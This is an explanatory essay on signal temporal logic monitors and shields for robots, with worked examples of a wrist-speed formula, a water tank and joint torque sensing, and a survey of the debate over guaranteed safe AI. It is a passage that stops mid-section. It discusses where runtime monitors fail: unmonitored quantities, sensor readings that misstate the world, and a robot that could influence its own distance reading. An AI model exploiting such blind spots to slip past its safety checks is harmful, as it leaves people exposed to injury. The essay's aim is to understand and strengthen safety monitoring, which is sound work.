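# Harm that a signal temporal logic monitor does not see: unmonitored physical channels and altered sensor readings

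## What a signal temporal logic monitor reads and what it decides

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating what measured quantities must do over time. Engineers use it for software-controlled machines, such as engines, aircraft and robots. A formula might require a speed to stay at or below 0.25 metres per second for the next 60 seconds. A program called a monitor can read the speed while the machine runs and report whether the formula holds.

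A signal temporal logic formula is either true or false for any complete recording of the quantities it names. A robot can satisfy a safety formula and still injure someone, either through a quantity the formula leaves out, such as heat, or because a sensor reading no longer matches the physical quantity it is meant to measure.

### Why write a prohibition as a formula

Many current robots run on a learned policy called a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction in words into motion commands. Several of these models, including π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA, generate a chunk of future actions at a time. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) describes the usual scheme, in which the robot executes the first few actions, discards the rest and plans again from new images. Each action is a list of numbers. In the policy that *Rho* (2026) presents,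 the list has up to 32 entries and can represent joint or hand movements, on one arm or several. On other robots, the numbers are joint velocities or motor torques.

The same joint velocities can lift a cup from a table or drive the gripper into someone's ribs, depending on where that person stands. So a designer cannot forbid striking a person by removing one command from the set the robot can issue. The prohibition has to concern what the commands cause in the world over some stretch of time.

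Trained policies usually leave requirements about space, time and logic implicit inside the network, as *STeP* (2026) notes, so if a policy is trained not to strike people, nobody can point to where the network encodes that rule. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) keeps the rule outside the model. The model performs the task, a separate STL formula states the constraint, and separate code enforces the constraint without relying on the model to understand it.

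### Syntax, truth and robustness

A signal, in STL, is a real-valued quantity over time. The smallest formula is a predicate, f(x) ≥ c, where x is the list of signals, f is a function that returns one real number and c is a constant. "Speed at most 0.25" fits this form with f(x) = −v and c = −0.25. Larger formulas grow out of predicates by the following grammar, in which each vertical bar separates two permitted forms:

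φ ::= ⊤ | f(x) ≥ c | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | φ₁ U_[a,b] φ₂

Here ⊤ is the formula that is always true, and ¬, ∧ and ∨ are "not", "and" and "or". The operator U is "until", and its subscript [a,b] gives a time window from a to b units from now. "Eventually", F_[a,b] φ, abbreviates ⊤ U_[a,b] φ. "Always", G_[a,b] φ, abbreviates ¬F_[a,b] ¬φ, which means that φ holds at every moment in the window.

A formula has both a truth value and a robustness ρ, a number that measures by how much the signals satisfy or violate it. The table gives both, following Yüksel and Aksaray's definitions except that its predicates use "at least", as in Koll and Abbas's *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* (2026).

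| Formula | True at time t when | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ c | f(x(t)) is at least c | f(x(t)) − c |
| ¬φ | φ is false at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | both are true at t | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | at least one is true at t | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| G_[a,b] φ | φ is true at every t′ from t+a to t+b | the lowest ρ(φ, t′) in the window |
| F_[a,b] φ | φ is true at some t′ from t+a to t+b | the highest ρ(φ, t′) in the window |
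| φ₁ U_[a,b] φ₂ | φ₂ is true at some t′ in the window, and φ₁ is true from t to t′ | for each t′ in the window, take the smaller of ρ(φ₂, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ₁) between t and t′; the robustness is the highest of these values |

A positive robustness value means the signals satisfy the formula with some margin, and a negative value means they violate it. Conventions differ for zero. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, count it as satisfaction, while Yüksel and Aksaray require a value above zero before allowing an action.

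One temporal operator can contain another. In an example from Koll and Abbas, at every moment between 0 and 100 milliseconds, a critical separation is followed 6 to 10.5 milliseconds later by a negative acceleration. This formula has an "eventually" inside an "always". The windows add up, so signals as late as 110.5 milliseconds can affect the answer, and this length of time is called the formula's horizon.

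### A formula for a robot's wrist

Take a robot arm that works near people, and let d be the measured distance in metres from its wrist to the nearest person. Let v be the speed of the wrist in metres per second. A designer who wants to forbid striking might write:

G_[0,60](d ≥ 0.5 ∨ v ≤ 0.25)

The formula holds if, at every moment in the next 60 seconds, the wrist moves no faster than 0.25 m/s whenever the nearest person is less than half a metre from it. If nobody comes that close, the formula holds at any speed, which becomes a weakness once a robot can influence the reading of d, the distance between the wrist and the nearest person.

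Suppose that the monitor receives three samples.

| d (m) | v (m/s) | d − 0.5 | 0.25 − v | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.35 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

"Or" takes the larger margin within each sample, and "always" takes the smallest result over time. The robustness of these samples is therefore 0.05, which comes from the sample with the person at 0.4 m, when the wrist was 0.05 m/s below its limit. A sample of (0.4, 0.3) would have given −0.05, and a single such sample makes the whole formula false.

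The formula has no term for striking and does not forbid touching. A wrist that touches someone's chest at 0.2 m/s has d = 0 and a robustness of 0.05, the same robustness it would have at that speed from 0.4 m away. The designer has used a condition on distance and speed in place of striking itself, hoping that every strike will violate the condition.

The values in the last column also have different units. The 0.4 is in metres, while 0.05 and 0.15 are in metres per second, so taking the minimum compares a length with speeds. With speed in centimetres per second, the column would read 0.4, 5 and 15. The minimum would then be 0.4, and the moment closest to a violation would appear to be the one when the person was furthest away. The sign of the result stays the same, so the verdict does not change, but the size of the number means little. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative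 Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, trace this problem to the standard robustness definition and suggest normalising signals and thresholds by known operating bounds. If d runs from 0 to 2 m and v from 0 to 1 m/s, dividing each margin by its signal's range gives 0.2, 0.05 and 0.15, all without units.

The same problem arises when requirements are joined by "and". *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes a robot that must keep its position above 5, on a scale to 10, and its battery above 30, on a scale to 100. At position 6, the unscaled robustness is 1 whether the battery is at 31 or 100. The choice of units also affects how efficiently automated testing finds violations, which *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) calls the "scale problem".

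While the robot is still moving, a monitor has only the beginning of the minute-long recording, such as these three samples. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore compute an interval from the worst robustness that any continuation could produce to the best. With the scaled margins, the interval after the three samples runs from −0.25 (a later moment with the wrist at full speed against the person) to 0.05. The upper end is 0.05 because the robustness of "always" cannot exceed its lowest value so far. The interval includes both negative and positive values, so the verdict is still open. One sample of (0.4, 0.3) would lower the upper end to −0.05 and make the violation certain, whatever the robot did next. Satisfaction is certain only when the minute is over.

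### Monitors and shields

A monitor computes this verdict and reports it. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a software library of the same name that generates such monitors from formulas. To monitor a system while it runs, the library rewrites a formula about the next minute as one about the past minute, and it publishes the current robustness after each new sample. Any response depends on the other software that receives this value.

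*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) defines a shield as a mechanism that restricts or overwrites the actions an agent proposes, to enforce a specification while interfering as little as possible. Ideally, a shield blocks an action exactly when safety could no longer be guaranteed after that action.

To do so, a shield has to look ahead. Suppose the wrist is moving at 1 m/s towards a person standing still 0.55 m away, and the arm can brake at 5 m/s² at most. The wrist formula holds now, with a margin of 0.05 m. But slowing to 0.25 m/s takes more than 9 cm, and only 5 cm remain before the speed limit applies, so a violation is already unavoidable. A monitor reports the violation when it happens. A shield must start braking when the wrist is about 0.6 m away, which requires a model of how the arm responds to commands and an assumption about how the person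 moves. To enforce rules about acceleration or jerk, a shield also needs memory. Acceleration depends on three successive positions, and Cano and colleagues prove that a shield for it has to store two past positions.

Baird and Coogan, in *Runtime Assurance from Signal Temporal Logic Safety Specifications*, built a mechanism of this kind for continuous commands. At each time step, an unverified controller proposes an input, and their program searches for the closest input that still allows some sequence of later inputs to keep the formula true. The sequence must also end in a set of states from which the system can stay safe indefinitely. They tested the mechanism in simulation on a point mass that accelerates in response to its input. The output had to stay within 10% of 1, but could leave that range for up to two seconds if it then returned and stayed there for two seconds.

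The controller constantly pushed outwards. With one-second time steps, the filtered output stayed at 1.1 for two seconds, went to 2.1 for two seconds and returned to 1.1. This satisfies the formula, which limits how long the output may stay outside the range but not how far it may go. If the designer minded an output of 2.1, the formula was wrong, and enforcing it correctly would not have helped. Baird and Coogan add a constraint at 1.3 in a later run.

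Enforcement on learned robot policies is at an early stage. Yüksel and Aksaray's method works on pretrained models that choose from a finite set of actions. It checks whether each candidate action has a continuation that satisfies the specification, then moves all the probability to the actions that pass, while staying as close as possible to the model's original preferences. They tested it in simulation, and its guarantee covers deterministic systems with known dynamics. Baird and Coogan also assume known dynamics, and leave bounded uncertainty to future work. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses control barrier functions, which adjust commands near the edge of a permitted region, to keep STL tasks satisfied while a policy is still learning.

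### State, reading and signal

In the wrist formula, d and v are computed values rather than facts about the room, so it helps to distinguish the state of the world, the sensor readings and the signals that the formula names.

The state includes the position of the person's hand, the speed of every part of the arm and the temperature of whatever the gripper holds. The readings are what the sensors deliver, such as the pixels of a camera image and the angles of the joints. Yüksel and Aksaray write this step as y = h(x), where x is the robot's physical state and y is the reading, and they note that y generally gives only partial information about the surroundings. Software then turns the readings into signals. It might calculate v from the joint angles and the lengths of the arm's links, and estimate d with a program that finds people in camera images. The monitor receives these signals and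 its verdict depends only on them, so equal signals always get equal verdicts.

An error anywhere along this route enters the monitor's calculation as if it were a correct value. Suppose the person is 0.4 m away, the image software estimates 0.6 m, and the wrist moves at 0.5 m/s. Before scaling, the monitor computes a robustness of 0.1, which means the requirement is satisfied. With the true distance, the same correct arithmetic would give −0.1, a violation.

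Yamaguchi and colleagues distinguish true positions from perceived ones in a simulation of Toyota's Human Support Robot, a wheeled base with one arm. Their collision rule requires that for three seconds the true distance between the robot's position and every obstacle, person or prohibited region exceed 0.3 m. A separate rule limits the error between perceived and true positions to 0.1 m, with some tolerance for brief lapses. When they fed the path planner wrong waypoints, the robot hit a desk. The rule for the planner failed before the collision rule did, which pointed to the faulty component. They could check the collision rule against true positions because the simulator supplies them. On a real robot, the monitor would have estimated positions instead, and checking perception would require an independent source of true positions.

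Even with perfect positions, that collision rule does not cover every collision. It uses the position of the robot's base on the floor plan, but the robot's arm is about 0.6 m long. When stretched out, the arm could touch something while the base kept its 0.3 m clearance.

On robots that use ROS, a common messaging system, an RTAMT monitor subscribes only to the variables in its formula. A force sensor on the same robot could publish alarming values without changing a verdict about d and v. Interface-aware STL, an extension that RTAMT supports, sorts the variables into inputs, which come from the surroundings, and outputs, which the system produces. With d as an input and v as an output, a monitor could measure how well the robot's speed responded to a person's approach.

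The wrist formula constrains two computed numbers. It has no variable for contact at the elbow, forearm or any other link, or for the force of any contact. It also omits temperature, what the gripper holds, how far that object extends beyond the wrist, and whether it is sharp. The positions of objects the robot has picked up, pushed or put down are not included either. A single evaluation stops at 60 seconds, so it does not cover an object that falls on someone an hour later.

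## Why no formula can separate two motions that give the same readings

Suppose a robot carries a mug past someone seated at a table, and the mug tips and spills water on the person's hand. On Monday the water is cold, but on Tuesday it has just boiled and scalds the person. The robot's wrist follows the same path at the same speed on both days and the person sits in the same place, so the monitor receives the same values of d and v throughout. Every formula about d and v, including the wrist formula, therefore gives the same verdict on both days.

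To prove this in general, let x be a complete course of events in the world during the recording, including the positions of people and objects, the temperature of the water, and the state of the sensors, down to a smear on a lens or electrical noise in a circuit. Let h be the observation map, which takes x to the signals y = h(x) that the monitor receives. This map includes the software that computes signals from raw readings. Because the noise is part of x, the same x always gives the same y.

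Suppose two trajectories, x and x′, give the same readings, so that h(x) = h(x′). Such trajectories are called indistinguishable. The truth of a predicate f(y(t)) ≥ c depends only on the reading y at time t, so it is the same for both trajectories at every moment. "Not", "and" and "or" combine truth values at a single moment, and "until" combines them over a stretch of time, so formulas built with these operators also have the same truth value for both. Every STL formula can be built this way, including those with "always" and "eventually", so every formula is true for both x and x′ or false for both. By the same argument, with margins in place of truth values, the robustness is also equal.

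### The cost of forbidding every harm

Let H be the set of harmful trajectories. A formula that forbids all of them must be false for every recording that some member of H produces, and it is then also false for any harmless trajectory with the same recording. So it forbids at least the set

h⁻¹(h(H)),

which contains every trajectory whose signals match those of a harmful one. A formula about d and v that rules out Tuesday's scald also stops the robot from carrying cold water along the same path. The designer can accept some scalds or give up some harmless deliveries, but no rewording of the formula avoids the choice.

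The proof uses only the fact that a temporal logic formula depends on y alone. A neural network that receives only d and v also gives the same output for both motions, even if its training data included thousands of accidents. A human supervisor who sees only those two numbers on a screen can't tell the motions apart either. Randomness doesn't help, because a monitor that raises the alarm with a probability based only on y and catches 90% of scalds like Tuesday's also raises the alarm on 90% of days like Monday.

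Using past readings helps only when the recordings differ somewhere. Someone who has just walked up to the robot and someone who has stood still for a minute may both be 0.4 m away now, but a formula about past values of d can distinguish them. Monday and Tuesday also have the same past values, so to separate them the designer has to change h, for instance by adding a thermal camera, or find a reason to rule one of them out.

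Missing data can make this problem hard to notice. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, describe a simulated rover that inspects barrels in a nuclear facility. One of their formulas holds if the rover inspects a barrel, finds no cut in it and moves on to the next. Their example recording contains barrel 1, then barrel 2, and no report of a cut. A standard monitor treats every statement missing from the recording as false rather than unknown, so it reports that the formula is true. But the recording would look the same if barrel 1 had a cut that the camera missed.

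Ferrando and Malvone therefore split each statement into "known to be true" and "known to be false" versions. They also let the designer declare which statements the monitor cannot tell apart. Their monitor can change what it observes while it runs, which amounts to changing h.

Two motions can also give an STL monitor the same readings when software replaces missing data with a default value. If a person detector publishes d = 10 whenever it finds nobody, the readings satisfy the wrist formula with a margin of 9.5 m even when someone is hidden behind a shelf.

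### Monitors that allow for sensor error

Even a quantity with its own sensor has some uncertainty, because sensors are inexact and one reading fits many true values. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2022), in *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic*, work out what a monitor can conclude in that situation. Their formulas concern the true quantities. The monitor has only readings, and from these it considers the set of possible ground truths, which contains every trajectory consistent with all the readings so far. Its verdict is "true", "false" or "inconclusive", and they define four properties that such a monitor may have:

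- A sound monitor reports "true" only if every trajectory in the set satisfies the formula, and "false" only if every one violates it.
- A complete monitor always returns some verdict, which may be "inconclusive".
- A conclusive monitor reports "inconclusive" only if the set contains both a trajectory that satisfies the formula and one that violates it.
- An exact monitor is sound, complete and conclusive.

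A monitor that answers "inconclusive" to everything is sound and complete, and also useless, which is why the definition of exactness includes conclusiveness.

With formulas of this kind, a designer can even write a rule about the temperature of the water in the mug, but the equal-readings argument still applies. Without a thermometer, cold water and boiling water are both possible ground truths, so an exact monitor returns "inconclusive" on both Monday and Tuesday.

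Where a sensor exists, Finkbeiner and colleagues show that a monitor can extract more information from its readings than one might expect. They split the error of each reading into an offset, which is unknown but constant, and noise, which varies from one reading to the next. Sensor data sheets routinely state a bound for each. In an example adapted from theirs, a quantity must stay between 2 and 5, and the offset and the noise are each at most 0.5 in either direction. The sensor reads 5.7 at one moment and 1.6 at another.

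With a total error of up to 1, the reading of 5.7 fits any true value from 4.7 to 6.7, and the reading of 1.6 fits any from 0.6 to 2.6. Each interval overlaps the permitted range, so neither reading proves a violation. A monitor that estimates the quantity at each moment and then evaluates the formula on those estimates must return "inconclusive".

The offset, however, is the same at both moments. If the true value behind 5.7 was at most 5, then offset and noise together added at least 0.7. Noise adds at most 0.5, so the offset is at least 0.2. If the true value behind 1.6 was at least 2, then offset and noise together subtracted at least 0.4. Noise subtracts at most 0.5, so the offset is at most 0.1. The offset cannot meet both conditions, so the quantity left its range at at least one of the two moments. The monitor can therefore detect a violation but cannot determine at which moment it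 occurred.

Subtracting the readings gives the same result more directly, because the constant offset cancels. The readings differ by 4.1, and noise can account for up to 1 of that. The true values therefore differ by at least 3.1, but the permitted range is only 3 wide. If the reading of 1.6 were 1.8 instead, any offset from 0.2 to 0.3 would fit both readings and the verdict would be inconclusive.

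Finkbeiner and colleagues automate this reasoning by writing the readings, the error bounds and the formula as one system of constraints. A solver then searches for a trajectory that fits the readings and satisfies the formula, and for another that fits the readings but violates the formula. If it finds both, the verdict is inconclusive. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that this procedure is exact.

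They also prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm solves all such problems in a time that grows only polynomially with their size. With exact readings at discrete moments, polynomial time is enough. In the hardness proof, the signals all read 0, and noise hides whether each true value is positive or negative. A formula can then encode any logical puzzle by using the unknown signs as true-or-false variables, and the monitor has to solve the puzzle to reach its verdict.

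Finkbeiner and colleagues add that this matters little in practice, because hardly anyone would install sensors that provide so little information. One solver took 9.4 milliseconds on an example with five time steps. The wrist formula would have about 600 time steps at ten samples a second. Finkbeiner and colleagues expect larger problems to remain practical, but they tested only small prototypes.

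These guarantees depend on the stated error bounds. If a sensor errs by more than its data sheet allows, as a faulty glucose sensor can, the set of possible ground truths may not include what happened. An exact monitor can then give a definite but wrong verdict.

### A model in place of a sensor

A designer who cannot add a sensor can still describe how the system behaves and discard every trajectory that doesn't fit the description. Suppose water flows at 2 litres a minute into a 100-litre tank that has no level sensor and starts with between 20 and 60 litres. The tank must not overflow, so the formula requires the level always to stay at or below 100 litres. The description of the inflow is enough to settle some verdicts.

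| Minutes since the start | Level in the tank | Has it overflowed? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 to 80 litres | No |
| 20 | 60 to 100 litres | No, but it may be full |
| 30 | Between 80 litres and full | Inconclusive |
| 41 | Full | Yes |

The tank overflows after 20 minutes if it started at 60 litres, and after 40 minutes if it started at 20 litres. A monitor that has to guarantee no overflow must therefore stop the inflow at minute 20. If the tank started at 20 litres, it then holds only 60, and 40 litres of its capacity go unused because the sensor is missing.

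A wrong model does more harm. If the valve delivers 2.5 litres a minute, a tank that started at 60 litres overflows at minute 16, and the monitor keeps reporting no problem for the next four minutes. If the designer allowed for any inflow between 1.5 and 2.5 litres a minute, the monitor would have to close the valve at minute 16, when the tank might hold as little as 44 litres.

*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) uses models in this way for events that no sensor registers. Its logic describes events in time instead of continuous signals, but the same principle applies. In one example, event a must occur within the first 10 units of time, and event b must not occur within the first 20. For instance, a could be a completed self-test and b an internal fault. The monitor observes a at time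 0, again between times 6 and 7, and again between times 15 and 16. It cannot observe b, so it cannot reach a verdict from these observations alone.

They then assume that, in this system, b never occurs in the first unit of time or within 10 units after an a. The a at time 0 now rules out a fault until time 10. The next a rules it out until at least time 16, and the last until at least time 25. So at time 16, four units early and without any reading of b, the monitor can report that the rule holds for all of the first 20 units.

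The monitor that Cimatti and colleagues describe has a fourth verdict, "out-of-model", for observations that contradict the assumption. A b that follows an a too soon triggers this verdict, but only if b is observable. Suppose that b is unobservable and a fault occurs five units after a self-test. The assumption is false, but the observations are the same as in a run without a fault, so the monitor wrongly reports that the rule holds. Like the formula, the check on the model cannot separate two runs that give the same readings.

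### Detecting harm and foreseeing it

Sampath and colleagues, in *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (1995), asked when a system's observable events are enough to reveal a hidden fault. They modelled a system as a set of possible event sequences, in which some events are observable and others are not. A fault is diagnosable if, within a bounded number of events after it, the observations rule out every sequence without the fault. This fails when a sequence with the fault and a sequence without it can produce the same observations, however long the system is observed.

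A moisture sensor on the floor under the tank would make an overflow diagnosable. If the sensor reacted within a minute of the first spill, a formula that requires the floor to stay dry would separate tanks that have overflowed from those that have not, and an operator could close the valve with only about 2 litres on the floor.

But the floor sensor does nothing to prevent the spill. At minute 19 the floor is dry whether the tank started at 60 litres or at 20, and an overflow may be one minute away or 21. A shield chooses its action from the readings so far, so it must do the same thing in both cases. The recordings differ only once water reaches the floor, and by then the harm has happened. A difference in the readings is useful to a shield only if it appears before the last moment at which the shield can still act.

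An event is predictable if, at some moment before it happens, the readings already show that it must happen within a set time. A float switch at 80 litres would make the overflow predictable. The switch trips between minutes 10 and 30, and the tank is always full exactly ten minutes later. The shield can let the water run for those ten minutes and close the valve when the tank is full, so this one yes-or-no signal recovers all the capacity that the shield had to leave empty when it relied on the model alone.

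With neither sensor, the tank has an estimation gap between minutes 20 and 40, because no one can tell from the readings whether it is overflowing. The floor sensor closes that gap, apart from its delay of up to a minute, but leaves a prediction gap. A correct verdict after the harm has begun may be good enough for a spill that someone can mop up, but it is much less useful for a burn or a broken bone, because it cannot undo the injury.

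### Acting on an inconclusive verdict

A monitor may return "inconclusive", but a shield must either close the valve or leave it open. A shield that treats "inconclusive" as a violation closes the valve at minute 20 and wastes up to 40 litres of capacity, while one that treats it as satisfaction waits until minute 40 and spills up to 40 litres.

A designer might prefer a compromise based on probability. If every starting level from 20 to 60 litres is equally likely, there is a 25% chance that the tank has overflowed by minute 25, and the designer could weigh that against the value of a fuller tank. But the 25% comes entirely from the assumption about starting levels, because the set of possible ground truths contains no probabilities. Finkbeiner and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of their method to future work.

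Closing a valve is safe, but many machines have no similarly safe action. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose disabling an AI system when there are signs that the model behind its safety proof is inaccurate, but they note that disabling the controller of a moving self-driving car would be dangerous. They therefore want a trustworthy backup system that can bring the machine to a safe state.

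*In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (2025), by Nora Ammann, a co-author of that paper, describes the "black-box simplex" architecture as a way to organise the handover. An advanced controller may act only while the system stays in states from which a simpler, more cautious controller could recover. The advanced controller then needs verification over only a few time steps, because the cautious one takes over as soon as the system is about to leave those states.

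This makes the check easier, but it still depends on sensor readings. Recovery is guaranteed only if the cautious controller can recover from every state that fits those readings. If the arm is moving too fast, the controller can recover by stopping it, but stopping the arm won't keep a mug of boiling water from spilling once it has begun to tip.

The best response to "inconclusive" is often to take another reading. For example, someone can put a dipstick in the tank at minute 20, or a robot can slow down and turn its camera towards the mug. This works only if an available sensor responds to the missing quantity and there is time to use it.

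### Can a world model supply what the sensors lack?

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a three-part design for giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. They argue that without a world model, a proof can cover only the relation between a system's inputs and outputs. The model lets the proof cover outcomes and lets the specification include variables that nobody observes. For the robot with the mug, such a specification could forbid scalding directly.

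The model helps if the sensors recorded something that bears on the missing quantity. Suppose the robot filled the mug itself, from a kettle it had switched on three minutes earlier. A model of kettles then rules out cold water, and the monitor can distinguish Tuesday from Monday. If somebody else filled the mug out of view, the model allows both temperatures, and the verdict is as inconclusive as before. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a specification for household robots that includes ensuring that no harm comes to humans. The world model in their sketch, which is only a few lines long, covers the layouts of homes, household tasks and constraints on the robot, but nothing in it would distinguish a hot mug from a cold one.

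Andrew Dickson argues against the proposal in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024). He says that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which a proof could start. Even with such rules, he adds, a prover would need more detailed data about the initial state of the world than anyone can collect.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, disputed the point about physics in a comment on Dickson's essay. He argued that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers can design systems with verification in mind. Another commenter answered that the approximations connecting particle physics to phenomena such as freezing water are local and rest on experiments at the higher level.

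Omohundro may well be right about the laws, but that does not answer the objection about initial states. In the tank example, the law is known exactly, at 2 litres a minute, and the only difficulty is the unknown starting level. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this in a footnote, where they say that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not determine. They propose to infer such facts from data, allowing cautiously for uncertainty.

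Ammann replies that a guarantee does not need complete data. A model can be correct without being precise, for example if it gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature. If the range it allows always contains the true value, a proof that covers the whole range also holds in the real world. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation. The tank model is one, and it did guarantee no overflow before minute 20.

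Her own example has this drawback. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it through the membrane of a human cell, which avoids simulating a whole body. She notes that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. These therapies, like the cold water on Monday, are harmless cases that a test cannot separate from harmful ones.

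People who may move require a still larger safety margin. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model should allow a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the proof should hold for all of them. An arm moving at 1 m/s had to start braking about 0.6 m from a person who stood still. If the model allows the person to approach at up to 2 m/s, the person can cover another 0.3 m while the arm slows down, so it has to start braking at about 0.9 m. Ammann concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual humans do, and a robot working beside one person is close to that kind of problem. She expects the approach to work better for electrical grids and supply chains.

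In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the real world closely enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* states that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1% and ten steps a second, the guaranteed probability of safety over one minute is about 55%. A 99% guarantee would require ε below 0.002%, and someone would have to establish that figure by experiment.

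Ammann relies on a runtime monitor to catch a bad model. Her example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned to play in simulation. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to simulate, but three extra springs in the model approximated it well enough. No proof bounds the error of this approximation, but a monitor could compare the ball's real flight with the predicted one and switch to a backup controller when they diverge.

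This should work for a ball that the cameras can follow, but it fails for any error that leaves the readings as the model predicted, such as a wrong assumption about what is in the mug.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called runtime monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if one had a real guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if the model is correct, and the monitor tests whether it is. His stronger objection is that he doubts anyone can build overapproximations that are both sound and narrow enough to be useful, and he asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter thought it unfair to expect one less than a year after the paper, and said that projects funded by ARIA, a British government research agency, would test whether it can be done.

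ARIA's programme has £59 million. Nine teams in one part of it are working on quantitative safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of the Oxford projects is about coordinating electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid, the sort of problem Ammann considers suitable. Two months later, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) listed world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and noted that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

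Dalrymple sounded less hopeful in January 2026. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports that he told *The Guardian* the science we would need in order to rely on advanced AI systems was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He said the next best thing was to control and mitigate the downsides.

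## Contact that joint torque sensors do not register

The wrist formula limits speed near people but has no term for contact with them. A designer could add one, but few robot arms have touch sensors along their whole length, and many estimate contact from their joints instead. When someone pushes on an arm, the torques at its joints differ from those its motion alone would require, and software can compute the difference. Torque, the turning effect of a force, equals the force multiplied by the perpendicular distance from the joint's axis to the line along which the force acts, and is measured in newton metres (Nm).

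For an arm with a shoulder joint and an elbow joint, the rule might be

G_[0,60](|r₁| ≤ 10 ∧ |r₂| ≤ 10),

where r₁ and r₂ are the estimated external torques at the shoulder and the elbow, in Nm. None of the arms in the experiments below ran an STL monitor. Their collision detectors compared estimates like r₁ and r₂ with fixed thresholds, which is the same test that this formula applies at every moment.

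### How an arm estimates external torque

A joint torque sensor sits between the gearbox and the link that the joint moves. It contains an elastic part that twists slightly under load, and strain gauges turn the twist into a voltage. *Learning Physical Interaction* (Shan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers design these sensors to respond to torque about the joint's axis and as little as possible to forces and moments in other directions.

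The reading also includes the torque needed to hold the arm up and accelerate it, so software has to subtract that part. With friction left out, the arm obeys

M(q)q̈ + C(q,q̇)q̇ + g(q) = τ_m + τ_ext.

Here q lists the joint angles, and q̇ and q̈ are their speeds and accelerations. M describes the arm's inertia, C the forces that arise because moving links affect each other, and g the arm's weight. τ_m is the motor torque and τ_ext the external torque. Solving for τ_ext requires q̈, but most arms measure only q, and differentiating that noisy measurement twice gives a q̈ too noisy to be useful.

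Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, in *Robot Collisions* (2017), compare several ways around this problem and prefer the momentum observer, which works in four steps:

1. Compute the arm's generalised momentum, p = M(q)q̇, which needs only angles and speeds.
2. Rewrite the equation of motion as ṗ = τ_m + τ_ext − β, where β = g(q) − C(q,q̇)ᵀq̇. The acceleration has dropped out, and τ_ext is the only unknown on the right.
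3. Add up the momentum that the motors and gravity should have produced since the start, and compare it with the actual momentum. The scaled difference is the residual, r(t) = K[p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ(τ_m − β + r)ds], where K holds one positive gain k for each joint.
4. Use r as the estimate. Differentiating step 3 gives ṙ = K(τ_ext − r), so each residual moves towards the external torque at its own joint, with a delay of about 1/k.

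Suppose a motor applies 6 Nm to a single joint for a tenth of a second, with no gravity or friction. The joint's momentum should grow by 0.6 kg·m²/s. If it grows by only 0.4, an external torque averaging 2 Nm must have opposed the motion.

Noise limits the gain k. On the arm Haddadin and colleagues used, k could be between 25 and 75 per second, which gives a delay of 13 to 40 milliseconds. The residual is never exactly zero because the model of the arm has errors, so an engineer can set a threshold by recording the largest residual during motions without contact and adding a margin. Haddadin and colleagues warn that a detector with such a threshold may miss light contacts and report soft ones late.

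They used the DLR/KUKA Lightweight Robot, a seven-joint arm from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the manufacturer KUKA. They set each threshold at 5% of the joint's maximum torque, which gives 9 Nm for the first two joints, 4 Nm for the next two and 1.75 Nm for the last three. These thresholds caused no false alarms anywhere in the workspace. A limit of 10 Nm is close to the 9 Nm they used at the shoulder.

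In one test, a person blocked the moving arm by hitting its fourth link. The residuals at joints 2 and 4 crossed their thresholds, and the arm stopped in about 200 milliseconds. Joints 1 and 3 gave no alarm because the force produced no torque about their axes.

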